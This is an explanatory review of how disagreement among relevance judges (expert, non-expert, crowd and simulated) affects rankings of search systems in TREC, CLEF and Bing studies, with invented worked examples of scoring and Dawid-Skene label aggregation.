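In TREC's 2007 Enterprise track, systems searched the public web pages of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The agency's science communicators, who write overview pages for the public, supplied the topics. Systems had to find the key pages for such an overview, so a good page had to be authoritative as well as on the subject.

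Soboroff and colleagues compared three kinds of judge on this material. Gold judges were experts in the task and had written the topics, silver judges were experts who had not written the topics, and bronze judges were not experts and had not written the topics. The groups agreed poorly about which pages were relevant. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) reports how the choice of judges affected the ranking of systems on 33 of the track's 50 topics. The two scores used to rank the systems are versions of average precision and nDCG that allow for incomplete judging.

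| Rankings compared | Tau, average precision | Tau, nDCG | Pairs of systems reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and silver | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2 to 3% |
| Gold and bronze | 0.73 | 0.66 | 14 to 17% |

Silver judges disagreed with gold judges about individual pages, but their judgments ranked the systems almost identically, much as the secondary assessors' judgments did in TREC-4. Bronze judges' judgments did not match the gold ranking as closely, so knowing the task mattered more for the ranking than having written the topic.

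Soboroff and colleagues still preferred gold judges, because outsiders were unfamiliar with the task and the background to the topics, and their judgments changed how the systems compared. They called the differences between the three sets small but consistent. The consistency is more worrying than the size, since adding topics cannot correct an error that recurs on every topic. They seem to have hesitated over how strongly to state their conclusion. In the abstract that NIST lists, they write that bronze judges may be able to substitute for experts, with some caution, but in the published abstract they warn that bronze judges may not be able to.

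### Simulated assessors

Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, simulated bad judging to study its effects. They used data from TREC's Million Query track, which had a very large number of topics and few judged documents for each. This is a sensible way to spend a judging budget, since topics are the largest source of variation in such experiments, but organisers who do it are also tempted to hire cheap judges whose work nobody checks closely.

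The simulation took the track's real judgments as correct and replaced some of them with judgments that a certain type of assessor might have made. An optimist tends to call documents relevant and a pessimist tends to reject them. An unenthusiastic assessor rejects everything or alternates between yes and no to stay amused. A fatigued assessor tires as the work goes on, and a "Markovian" one lets each answer depend on the one before. (The track's logs gave some support for this last type. Assessors called a document relevant 22% of the time after a relevant document and 18% of the time after a non-relevant one.)

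Each type of assessor has a probability distribution. The simulation draws the chance that the assessor judges a document relevant from this distribution, then uses that chance to draw the answer. An optimist's chances are mostly near 1 and a pessimist's mostly near 0. Carterette and Soboroff rescored the systems on the altered judgments, compared the new ranking with the original, and repeated this with fresh draws. They reported that averages were robust but that the errors could have a large effect on the ranking. Optimists did more damage than pessimists, so they concluded that it is generally better to underestimate relevance than to overestimate it.

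This asymmetry arises because few documents are relevant. In an invented topic with 40 judged documents, 4 are truly relevant. A strict judge who wrongly rejects a quarter of the relevant documents makes 1 mistake, while a generous judge who wrongly accepts a quarter of the non-relevant documents makes 9. Two systems each return ten documents. System A returns the four relevant documents at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6, and System B returns only three of them, at ranks 2, 5 and 9.

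| Judgments | Called relevant | Truly relevant among these | Average precision, A | Average precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Strict judge | 3 | 3 | 0.50 to 0.92 | 0.14 to 0.41 |
| Generous judge, mistakes at random | 13 | 4 | 0.36 on average | 0.22 on average |
| Generous judge, mistakes mostly on B's documents | 13 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

System A stays ahead whichever document the strict judge drops. Nine of the thirteen documents the generous judge marks relevant are not, so the score mostly measures how well a system finds documents that fool this judge. If the mistakes fall at random, A's lead shrinks from 0.55 to about 0.15, and ordinary variation between topics can more easily reverse it. The last row assumes that the judge wrongly accepts five of B's documents, at ranks 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and one of A's, at rank 9. That could happen if the judge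 is fooled by pages that repeat the query's words and B is good at finding such pages. B would then gain in the same way on topic after topic. With equal numbers of relevant and non-relevant documents, the two judges would make the same number of mistakes, and most of the asymmetry would disappear.

In *Tolerance of Effectiveness Measures to Relevance Judging Errors*, Li and Smucker (2014) also simulated errors, using two TREC collections. Strict judging best preserved the ranking of systems under average precision and nDCG, but neutral judging was best for precision over the first ten documents. Keeping the scores themselves accurate required more generous judging than preserving the ranking did, so a judge can suit one use of a test collection and not another.

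When several non-experts judge each document, the rule for combining their answers also affects how strict the combined judgment is. Carterette and Soboroff suggested calling a re-judged document relevant only if both judges, or two out of three, said yes. Li (2013), in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Systems With Multiple Non-Expert Assessors*, also found strict assessors preferable, and adds that the strictness of the combined judgment depends on the standard of relevance as well as on the assessors.

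### Medical students and laypeople

Palotti and colleagues compared real groups of judges on a health search collection from CLEF 2015, a European counterpart of TREC. Twelve people looked at images or videos of medical conditions and wrote queries they might use to find out what was wrong, such as "fingernail bruises". Five medical students, paid 20 euros an hour, judged the results for 66 queries. Unpaid medical students re-judged documents for 44 of these queries as a class exercise, and laypeople from the researchers' own laboratories judged the same documents. The researchers then used each set of judgments to rank 42 runs.

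| Replacement for the paid students' judgments | Tau, precision over ten documents | Tau, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| A second paid student, where there was one | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Unpaid medical students | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Laypeople | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Random labels | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Palotti and colleagues conclude that disagreement within a group has little effect on the ranking, while disagreement between groups has a major effect. The comparison is uneven because only 13 of the 66 queries had two paid judges, so the two rankings in the first row share their judgments on the other 53. In the remaining rows, the judgments on all 44 queries are replaced. Replacing all of the paid students' judgments with those of other paid students might have lowered tau too.

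*Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) describes a fuller exchange, in which second assessors re-judged 28 combinations of topic and language from a test of search across languages. For Chinese, tau was between 0.83 and 0.88. Across all the languages, it was sometimes as low as about 0.62 for scores such as nDCG and about 0.50 for recall. The organisers thought the order of systems might still not change much, and noted that using so few topics adds random variation.

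The better evidence in the eHealth study is that the two groups applied different criteria. The unpaid students mostly asked whether a page matched the query. The paid students asked whether it supported the correct diagnosis, which the case description gave and the query did not. On seven queries that both had judged, the unpaid students' grades averaged 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 2, while one paid student's averaged 0.02. Medical knowledge alone cannot explain the gap, because both groups were medical students. Palotti and colleagues suspect that the unpaid students lacked training in the task.

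Paid students could differ in the same way, so belonging to the same group did not guarantee that two judges applied the same standard. One student rejected pages that discussed alternative diagnoses, while another accepted them. On the three queries they both judged, their average grades were 0.01 and 0.27.

The ranking of systems depended less on which group judged when the judges rated how easily a patient could understand a page. Replacing one group's ratings with another's gave taus of 0.82 to 0.90, and Palotti and colleagues suggest leaving these ratings to laypeople. However, the score they used combines understandability with relevance, and they changed only the understandability ratings, so part of every system's score was the same in both rankings.

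They also varied the wording of the request, using three differently worded queries for most conditions. When they kept only one wording per condition, the resulting rankings had taus of 0.60 to 0.82 with the full ranking. By precision over ten documents, one run came second with one set of wordings, twentieth with another, and eighth with all of them. Some of this movement comes from using a third as many queries, but it supports Harter's complaint that repeating the judgments on a fixed query misses much of the variation among real users.

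### Assessors who contradict themselves

Near-duplicate documents had already shown that a TREC assessor's idea of relevance drifts over time. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011), used them to measure how often assessors contradict themselves. When an assessor had judged at least one document in a near-duplicate pair relevant, they had rejected the other in 15 to 19% of cases, depending on the collection. These contradictions were concentrated in certain topics. In the two web collections, about a quarter of the topics with enough duplicates to test had more contradictions than chance would explain, with rates between 36 and 79%. TREC's first 100 topics had unusually long statements and a slightly lower contradiction rate, 13%, but Scholer and colleagues thought the difference was too small to attribute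 to length.

Assessors were more consistent when they had seen similar documents between the two duplicates, which probably reminded them of their earlier decision. They also tended to repeat the answer they had just given. In the collection of US government pages, assessors judged 42% of documents relevant when they had just judged another one relevant, compared with 20% overall. This might have happened because relevant pages were next to one another in the file, so Scholer and colleagues checked the duplicates that had received contradictory answers. The answer for the second duplicate still tended to match the answer for the document just before it. The University of Waterloo's judges, who worked through lists of search results in which similar documents came up together, contradicted themselves on 8% of pairs, half the rate of NIST's assessors on the same topics.

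Scholer and colleagues then split the relevant documents for each topic into those judged early and those judged late, and ranked the systems on each half. Tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 over eight years of TREC. In six of those years it was clearly lower than for random halves, and in TREC-8 only three systems were in the top ten of both rankings. Drifting standards are one possible cause. Another is that the early and late halves in the news collections came from different newspapers and agencies, because assessors saw the documents in order of document number.

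### Students, professionals and the authors' second thoughts

Because topic authors make such mistakes, a careful outsider might produce equally useful judgments. In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023), Sakai, Tao and colleagues tested this on a web collection with 50 topics. The seven researchers wrote the topics and judged 10,333 documents between them. Two groups of bronze judges then judged every document again: students at Waseda University in Tokyo, paid by the hour, and professional labellers at a Chinese company.

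| | Topic authors | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per document | 25.7 | 40.7 | 20.8 |
| Share of documents called relevant | 31% | 36% | 46% |
| Kappa with the topic authors | | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Tau with the topic authors' ranking, nDCG | | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Tau between two halves of the topics, nDCG | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.27 |

The professionals took about twice as long over each document as the students, and their judgments ranked the 18 runs much more like the topic authors' judgments did. This difference barely shows in kappa, where the two values are close enough that the gap could be due to chance. For the last row, Sakai and colleagues repeatedly split 25 of the topics at random and compared the rankings from the two halves. The professionals' judgments gave a more repeatable ranking than the topic authors' judgments. Sakai and colleagues conclude that the motivation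 and training of the bronze judges probably matter more than whether a judge counts as gold or bronze.

That explanation is plausible but hard to isolate with only five judges in each group, who also differed in employer and experience. The taus are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.54 to 0.86 for the professionals and 0.19 to 0.71 for the students. The students were the most generous of the three groups, and based on the simulations, we would expect that to cause trouble too.

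The topic authors also rejudged 218 documents that they had rejected but both bronze judges had accepted, with at least one of the two judges rating the document highly relevant. They changed their minds about 102, or 47%. They often wrote in their notes that they did not know why they had missed the document. These reversals are only about 3% of the documents that the topic authors had rejected on the topics concerned, but they would add 6% to the number accepted.

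This second look was not blind, because the authors knew that others had found these documents relevant. They also had only about ten to read per topic, compared with two hundred the first time. They did not re-examine documents that they alone had accepted, so they could discover only that they had been too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered their judgments of AI-written answers where a language model had disagreed with them. They adopted the model's judgment more often when the question lay outside their exact speciality. A judge who reverses a decision may have noticed a mistake, or may just be less sure of the subject than the other judge seems to be.

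### When disagreement is harmless

For any two systems, one can write

measured gap = true gap + bias + noise.

Bias is the amount by which the judges favour one system on a typical topic, and noise is the unpredictable variation between topics. Averaging over n topics divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of n but does not reduce the bias. As an invented example, suppose system A's true lead over system B is 0.02 and the noise on a single topic has a standard deviation of 0.10. Without bias, B comes out ahead 8% of the time with 50 topics and 0.2% of the time with 200. If the judges favour B by 0.03, B comes out ahead 76% of the time with 50 topics and 92% with 200, so the extra topics make the wrong result look more certain.

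Disagreement between judges does not harm a ranking of search systems if it is random and there are enough topics to average it out, or if it raises or lowers all the systems' scores together. Occasional mistakes are usually harmless in these ways, as are most disagreements over borderline documents. Judges who apply a different standard can do more harm, because some systems may meet that standard better than others. For example, a health search engine that matches words will score higher with judges who look for the query's words than with judges who look for the diagnosis.

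Overlap and kappa do not distinguish these cases. Comparing the judges' average grades would reveal a difference as large as the one between 0.50 and 0.02, but not a judge who is generous to one kind of page and strict with another. A better check is to have a second judge re-judge some topics and see whether the changes repeatedly help the same systems.

Telling judges what the searcher needs can reduce differences in their standards. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Kinney and others, in which non-experts judged search results more accurately after reading short statements of intent written by experts. They also describe experiments on relative judgments, reported by Chouldechova and Mease in 2013, in which people chose the better of two pages of Google results. People who had written the query chose more reliably than those who had not.

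## Crowdsourced relevance judgments

Around 2008, search researchers began to hire judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post or take small paid tasks. These judges knew even less about the topics than TREC's outsiders did. Omar Alonso and colleagues at A9, Amazon's search company, divided the judging among many strangers, who each did a little, and called their version TERC, a play on TREC. The Noisy Channel's *mechanical turkey* (2008) quotes their reason for this approach, that hiring expert judges for each new evaluation could be very expensive.

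### One topic, 290 judgments

Alonso and Mizzaro (2009), in *Can we get rid of TREC assessors?*, compared crowd workers' judgments with TREC's own on a single topic about the space programme. Ten workers judged each of 29 documents, 15 that TREC had judged relevant and 14 that it had judged irrelevant. Alonso and Mizzaro revised the task over five rounds because they had to cut TREC's four pages of guidelines to a few sentences on a screen. They put the instructions into plainer English, added coloured examples and replaced a four-point scale with yes or no. In the last round, workers first had to score at least 60% on a qualification test.

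The workers answered yes 91% of the time for documents that TREC had judged relevant and 49% of the time for documents it had rejected. A worker therefore agreed with TREC 72% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43. Two of NIST's own assessors agreed with each other about as well in TREC-4, with a kappa of 0.44, although those documents were not chosen so that half would be relevant. But nearly all the workers' errors were yes answers to documents that TREC had rejected, and in simulations by Carterette and Soboroff, judges who were generous in this way did the most damage to rankings.

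The workers as a group disagreed with TREC on four documents. Alonso and Mizzaro read these documents, sided with the workers on three, and concluded that the workers were as good as the experts. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They already knew both answers when they read the documents, and under TREC's rules the topic's author decides what is relevant. They also scored no search systems, so the experiment could not show whether the workers' judgments would rank systems correctly. The workers' comments are better evidence that many of them took care. Workers explained their answer in 40% of the tasks, though they did not have to, and one pointed out that the "MIR" in an article was a political group, not the Russian space station.

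### The TREC Crowdsourcing track

NIST ran a crowdsourcing track from 2011 to 2013. In the first year, teams collected judgments from workers in one task and combined several workers' judgments into one answer per document in the other (NIST *Proceedings*, 2011). Vuurens and colleagues reported that many workers seemed to answer carelessly to earn more per hour. A team from Microsoft hired only workers in the United States and offered the best a $5 bonus. Mark Smucker of the University of Waterloo concluded that researchers who need only a few judgments may do better to make them themselves.

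In 2012 the teams judged documents for ten topics from TREC-8, and NIST checked their answers against a set of judgments in which someone had settled the disputes. The University of Iowa used software to group and order the documents, and paid workers to judge only some of them. According to NIST's results for one Iowa run, topics had on average 1,826 documents, 64 of them relevant, and the run found 41 of these and wrongly accepted 11 others. A run from York University, which combined workers' answers with an automatic method, accepted documents more readily. NIST's *TREC 2012 Crowdsourcing Track, Text Relevance Assessing Task (TRAT) results* (2012) show that it found 20 of the 27 relevant documents on topic 411 but also accepted 281 that were not relevant. Those 281 were only 14% of the topic's non-relevant documents but 93% of the documents the run accepted.

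According to NIST's *Proceedings* (2013), the 2013 track used web pages and topics from that year's Web track, so NIST could also test whether using a team's labels to rank the Web track's systems put them in the correct order. It measured this with AP correlation, a variant of tau by Yilmaz and colleagues that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It also calculated GAP, which scores how well the team's labels match NIST's.

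| Run | How the team made the labels | GAP | AP correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hrbust | Most frequent of 15 workers' labels | 0.392 | 0.480 |
| University of Delaware | Rules based on three search engines' rankings | 0.356 | −0.172 |

The two sets of labels matched NIST's about equally well, but one ranked the systems moderately well and the other slightly worse than chance. NIST may have scored the two runs on different numbers of topics. Delaware used no human judges. It counted a page as relevant if three search engines had ranked it highly enough, so a system probably scored higher if it resembled those engines and lower if it found good pages that they had missed. NIST's *TREC 2013 Crowdsourcing Track Results* (2013) also shows that the two measures are only loosely connected on individual topics. Delaware's labels had a GAP of 0.565 and an AP correlation of zero on topic 216, but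 0.242 and 0.505 on topic 243.

### Test questions and repeated labels

Organisers who hire crowd workers usually begin by hiding test questions among the real ones, using documents whose answers they already know. RMIT University did this in 2011. NIST (2011) records that the university bought 6,875 judgments of page images in about three hours for $133, or 2 cents each, and that 35% of the tasks were test questions. There were only 23 different test questions, so a worker who did enough tasks might have started to recognise them.

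A short test misses more cheats than a long one. Someone who answers yes or no at random has a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five questions right, but only a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20. Even a long test mainly catches people who are not reading, because organisers tend to choose test documents with clear answers. A worker can judge all of those correctly and still apply the wrong standard to borderline documents.

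The next step is to have several workers judge each document and take the majority's answer. If each worker is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of fifteen 95%. But adding workers makes the majority less reliable on documents that mislead most of them. If each worker is right about such a document only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of fifteen 21%.

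Majority vote also gives a careless worker's judgment the same weight as a careful worker's. Bennett and colleagues at Microsoft objected to this in 2011, and added that some topics take more knowledge to judge than others.

### One round of Dawid-Skene

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published an algorithm for estimating how often clinicians made mistakes in observing patients when nobody knew the right answer. It starts with a guess at the true answers, then alternates between using the guess to estimate each clinician's error rates and using those rates to improve the guess, until the estimates stabilize.

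In this invented example, three workers judge ten documents.

| Documents | Anna | Ben | Carla | Majority | Probability relevant after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes | relevant | 1.00 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | relevant | 1.00 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | relevant | 1.00 |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | relevant | 0.41 |
| 7, 8 | no | yes | no | not relevant | 0.12 |
| 9, 10 | no | no | yes | not relevant | 0.12 |

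The round begins with the majority's answers, under which six documents are relevant and four are not. Anna accepted five of those six documents and none of the other four. Ben and Carla each accepted five of the six and two of the other four.

The algorithm then reconsiders every document. It calculates how likely the three answers would be if the document were relevant (R) and if it were not (N):

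R = share of relevant documents × each worker's probability of giving that answer to a relevant document,

N = share of non-relevant documents × each worker's probability of giving that answer to a non-relevant one,

probability relevant = R / (R + N).

Anna rejected document 6, and Ben and Carla accepted it. Anna rejects one relevant document in six, while Ben and Carla each accept five in six, so R is 0.6 × 1/6 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.069. Anna rejects every non-relevant document, and Ben and Carla each accept half of them, so N is 0.4 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.100. The probability that document 6 is relevant is 0.069/0.169, or 0.41. Anna's rejection outweighs the two acceptances because Ben and Carla accept so many non-relevant documents. A second round, using the new probabilities in place of the majority's answers, lowers the probability to 0.29.

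### A mistake that the workers share

The calculation multiplies the workers' probabilities, which is correct only if they make mistakes independently. Suppose the topic is the Russian space station Mir, and four of the ten documents are about the political group with the same name. Ben and Carla see the word "Mir" and accept all four, but Anna reads them and rejects them. The three workers agree on the rest, accepting three and rejecting three.

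The majority now counts seven documents as relevant. By that standard, Ben and Carla have made no errors, and Anna has missed four of the seven. For each article about the political group, R is 0.7 × 4/7 × 1 × 1 = 0.4, and N is zero because neither Ben nor Carla has accepted a document that the majority rejected. The algorithm gives these articles a probability of 1 of being relevant, and further rounds change nothing. If the organisers also bar workers who often disagree with their colleagues, they will bar Anna. *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues, 2018) repeats an earlier warning by Abraham and others about "self-fulfilling loops", in which supposedly skilled workers all give the same wrong answer.

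Nothing in the workers' answers can reveal this mistake, so someone more reliable has to judge some of the documents. Bob Carpenter's version of the algorithm, which he entered in the 2011 track, can take in such known answers. Goldberg and colleagues, who applied their method to search at the shopping site eBay, used them differently. They had a trusted judge re-judge a sample of the cheap labels, which gives two rates: the share of relevant results that the cheap judges recognise (a) and the share of non-relevant results that they recognise (b). If g is the true share of relevant results, the cheap judges will report a share j:

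j = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − b), and so g = (j + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

Suppose cheap judges correctly label 90% of relevant pages and 80% of irrelevant ones. If they call 62% of a search engine's top results relevant, the true figure is (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 60%. The correction also adds uncertainty, because both accuracy rates are estimated from a sample. Goldberg and colleagues found that some apparently significant differences between search engines were no longer significant once they allowed for the judges' errors. If one engine returns more of the irrelevant pages that judges mistake for relevant, the judges' accuracy on irrelevant pages must be estimated separately for that engine, or the correction will leave its advantage in place.

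### Workers and NIST assessors on two collections

In *Mix and Match*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) tested both ways of combining labels on two TREC collections that Mechanical Turk workers and NIST's assessors had both judged. The workers on the newer collection also had to give a reason for each judgment. The kappas below are calculated from the paper's reported percentages.

| | Million Query 2009 | Web 2014 |
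|---|---|---|
| Documents judged by both | 3,277 | 5,000 |
| Workers' judgments | 20,535 | 25,099 |
| Agreement with NIST, majority vote | 65% (kappa 0.28) | 80% (kappa 0.60) |
| Agreement with NIST, Dawid-Skene | 70% (kappa 0.39) | 81% (kappa 0.62) |
| Called relevant by NIST | 54% | 45% |
| Called relevant by majority vote | 69% | 53% |
| Called relevant by Dawid-Skene | 58% | 48% |

Dawid-Skene helped most on the 2009 collection, where the workers varied most in reliability. It also removed much of their generosity in marking documents relevant, which majority vote had left in. It made little difference on the 2014 collection, where the workers were more alike. The 2014 labels were much better under either method. Asking workers for reasons may have helped, but the topics, documents and workers were different too.

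Kutlu and colleagues then looked for the cheapest way to combine the two kinds of judge. They ranked 35 systems on the first collection and 29 on the second, using a score called bpref that ignores unjudged documents, and calculated tau against the ranking from NIST's judgments alone. Their practical method sent the documents the systems ranked highest to NIST's assessors and the rest to the workers. A second method sent NIST the topics on which workers and NIST disagreed most. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing NIST's answers beforehand, but it gives an idea of how much a good prediction of disagreement would help.

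With the second method, tau reached 0.9 once NIST's assessors had judged 55% of the documents in the 2009 collection and 15 to 20% of those in the 2014 collection. The workers' labels alone must therefore have produced a tau below 0.9 on both collections. Part of the rise is automatic, because each added NIST judgment makes the mixture more like the set it is compared with. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, are more optimistic about the 2014 labels and conclude that workers can rank systems reliably. That seems fair for systems whose scores are far apart.

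The practical method did better than random selection on the 2014 collection, but not on the 2009 one. In the 2014 collection, workers agreed with NIST most often about the documents with the highest average rank, and least often about the group just below. The method therefore has experts judge the top-ranked documents, where workers make few mistakes, on the grounds that each mistake there does more harm to the scores. Agreement also varied across topics, with a standard deviation of 11 to 17 percentage points, so a developer who knew which topics confused the workers could save more money than one who knew only the ranks.

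### Tired judges and the left side of the screen

Commercial search engines collect far more labels, which can show patterns too small to see in an experiment. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed hundreds of millions of labels from Microsoft's search engine Bing. In April 2021 one of Bing's daily scores, which normally moved by about 0.1 points, dropped by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. As far as the researchers knew, the search engine had not changed, and new labels brought the score back to normal. The drop came mostly from judges in a few countries and began at the start of a major religious festival, so the researchers suspect that some of the judges were tired or hungry.

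Most of the analysis used judges' ratings of web pages on a five-point scale, converted to a range of 0 to 100.

| Influence | Effect on the rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | −3.8 (at night) to +2.7 (around midday) |
| Day of the week | −1.0 to +1.2 |
| Each hour of work without a long break | +1.1 |
| Each time the judge has seen the same website before | +0.5 |
| Spread of the middle half of judges | 13 to 15 |

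Two versions of Bing usually differ by at most a few points, so if judges rated one version's pages at 4 in the morning and the other's at lunchtime, the time of day alone could determine which version scored higher. This could easily happen by accident, since developers often have the old system's pages judged first and send out only the new system's additional pages later.

Judges also tended to repeat the first rating they gave in a session. After starting with "bad", they were 9% more likely than usual to choose "bad" again, and after starting with "perfect", they were 47% more likely to choose "perfect". The pages came in random order, so page quality does not explain this. The effect, known as anchoring, wore off after about ten pages.

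Comparing two things side by side avoids the problem of where to set the scale, but the position of each can affect which one people prefer. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained workers two copies of a page of search results, one with a neon green background that made it hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, and when it was on the right, 21% did. Among experienced judges, who gave more than 50,000 preferences on ordinary pages of results, the page on the left had an advantage of about 2%. Raters who compare two AI answers often see them side by side too.

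Organisers can keep most of these effects from changing a ranking of systems by having all systems judged at the same time, mixing the topics, and showing each system equally often on the left. The familiarity effect is harder to remove, because a system that returns many pages from well-known websites will gain from it whenever and in whatever order its results are judged. The Bing judges were trained, audited and paid by the hour, and Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more reason to hurry.

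### Agreement as a measure of quality

Organisers often cannot afford trusted judgments, so they take agreement between workers as a sign of quality. In *Considering assessor agreement in IR evaluation*, Maddalena, Roitero and colleagues (2017) noted that nobody had systematically checked whether higher agreement meant better judgments. The idea behind the practice is sound, because workers who answer at random agree only by chance, so very low agreement shows that something is wrong with the workers or the question.

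High agreement is harder to interpret because workers may be taking the same shortcut. Two careful workers who are each right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes, agree on 74.5% of documents, while two who judge relevance only by whether a document contains the topic's words agree on all of them. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but not for agreement that comes from a shared shortcut.

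The longer Bing's judges went without a break, the faster they answered and the less their ratings varied, with a slight drift towards good ratings for everything. Thomas and colleagues attributed this to fatigue rather than growing skill. Agreement could therefore rise as the work gets worse, because judges who all drift towards the same rating will agree more often even though each is checking less.

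Judges' accuracy on test questions can also fall with little change in how often they agree with each other. Bing's judges could work on several kinds of task in a day. For each additional kind a judge took on, accuracy on test questions was 0.3% lower and agreement with other judges was 0.06% lower. The two figures come from different questions, so the comparison is rough, but an organiser who watched only agreement would have seen a much smaller decline.

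Low agreement is not always a fault. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of the query "gps", for which a user might want a shop, the US government's GPS website or an encyclopedia article. Workers who disagree about whether the shop is relevant may be thinking of different users, and a majority vote would make the labels reflect only one kind of user.

All of these labels date from before chatbots were in common use, so the error rates are those of people. A worker today can pass the task to a language model. If Anna, Ben and Carla all use the same model, the three labels the organisers pay for amount to roughly one opinion, and the model's mistakes appear as unanimous answers. Majority vote would accept these answers, and Dawid-Skene would rate all three workers as excellent.

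## Re-judging the TREC 2019 Deep Learning collection

Most systems in the early TREC experiments matched words. Since 2019 the leading search systems have been neural networks trained on large sets of labelled examples, and the test collections have changed too. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment under these conditions, using the collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track.

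*Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers built the collection. The queries came from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, and the documents were 8.8 million short passages from web pages. NIST selected 43 queries and had assessors grade passages from 0 to 3. A passage graded 3 contains the exact answer, a 2 has an answer that is unclear or buried in other material, a 1 is related to the query but doesn't answer it, and a 0 is unrelated. The queries average eight words and have no description or narrative, whereas the topics in Voorhees's experiments could be nearly ninety words long.

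### Eight new judges

Parry and colleagues recruited eight retrieval researchers to work in four pairs. Both members of a pair judged every passage that NIST's assessor had graded 1 or higher for that pair's queries, plus a sample of the passages graded 0. Each person judged about 1,125 passages without seeing the original grades. They could look up unfamiliar subjects, but only with a special search engine, because an ordinary one might have led them to the published grades. They also wrote down what they took each query to mean.

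| Pair | Queries | Overlap with NIST's assessor included, four grades | The same, two grades | Overlap between the new judges only, two grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

Old and new judges rarely gave the same grade on the four-point scale. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant, overlap rose to 0.45 to 0.48, close to Voorhees's figures. The comparison is loose, because they define overlap as shared judgments divided by all judgments, which could include shared rejections. (Their kappas on four grades also match the overlaps to two decimals in all four groups, so one set of figures may be a copying error.)

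The new judges agreed better with each other than with NIST's assessor, but comparing rates of unanimous agreement exaggerates the gap, because three people will agree unanimously less often than two. Cohen's kappa shows a smaller gap: on two grades, it was 0.28 to 0.31 for pairs that included NIST's assessor and 0.34 to 0.47 for pairs of new judges. Some gap is expected because the new judges shared a profession and a set of instructions.

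### Two readings of one query

One of the most disputed queries was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy". Dysarthria is difficulty in speaking caused by poor control of the speech muscles. One judge imagined someone who has a brother or sister with cerebral palsy and wants to know how it will affect them. Another imagined a reader who already knows the medical terms and only wants to know which types of dysarthria cerebral palsy causes. This second judge rejected nearly all the passages because they did not name the types, although a general passage about speech problems in cerebral palsy could help the first reader. Kappa among the three judges was 0.06, which is hardly better than chance.

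Judges could also agree on what the searcher needed but differ on how fully a passage had to meet that need. For the query "is cdg airport in main paris", kappa was 0.08, although both new judges wanted the distance or travel time from Charles de Gaulle airport to the city. One accepted passages that said only that the airport was near Paris, and the other rejected most of these.

A written narrative might have prevented some of the disagreement. Parry and colleagues added narratives to three queries and gave each half of the judges a different version. Agreement was still much lower on the most disputed query than on the other two. They concluded that ambiguous wording in the query itself is the main cause of disagreement, but three queries are too few to be sure.

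### Which systems moved

Parry and colleagues then followed Voorhees's procedure, drawing 10,000 sets of judgments at random from the three judges. The mean tau with the official ranking was 0.897, or 0.879 with only the new judges' grades, so 5 to 6% of pairs of systems change places, compared with 3% in TREC-4. Scores were generally lower under the new judges, but the order of the systems stayed largely the same despite considerable disagreement about individual passages.

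As in TREC-4, some of this stability comes from wide gaps between systems' scores. Craswell and colleagues reported that the best run built on a pretrained language model scored 37% higher than the best traditional run on the original track's passage task. Parry and colleagues found that word-matching systems mostly kept their places. The largest changes in rank were among systems that use large language models to reorder a list of passages, and among smaller models distilled from them (trained to imitate their output). These are also the systems researchers today are most likely to want to compare.

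### The human ceiling

Parry and colleagues then treated the new judges as a search system. They sorted the passages for each query by the new judges' grades and scored this ranking against NIST's original grades, using nDCG over the first ten passages (nDCG@10). Averaging the two judges' grades gave a score of 0.81. Taking the higher of the two gave 0.79, and taking the lower gave 0.76.

A system that exactly reproduced the new judges' average opinion would therefore score 0.81 out of a possible 1. The leading systems at the time scored between 0.78 and 0.80, and 43 queries are too few to distinguish those scores from that of the human ranking. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring well above 0.81 may have fitted the original assessors' particular interpretations, and that a collection that can no longer separate the best systems has effectively expired.

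A system might legitimately score above 0.81, since that figure comes from only two people per query. The average of ten people's grades might predict a stranger's opinion better than the average of two, and so might a system that had learned what most readers want. The 0.81 limit also applies only to the top of the list. With unjudged passages left out, the judges' average ranking placed 86% of the relevant passages in its first hundred, while two leading systems based on language models placed 67% there.

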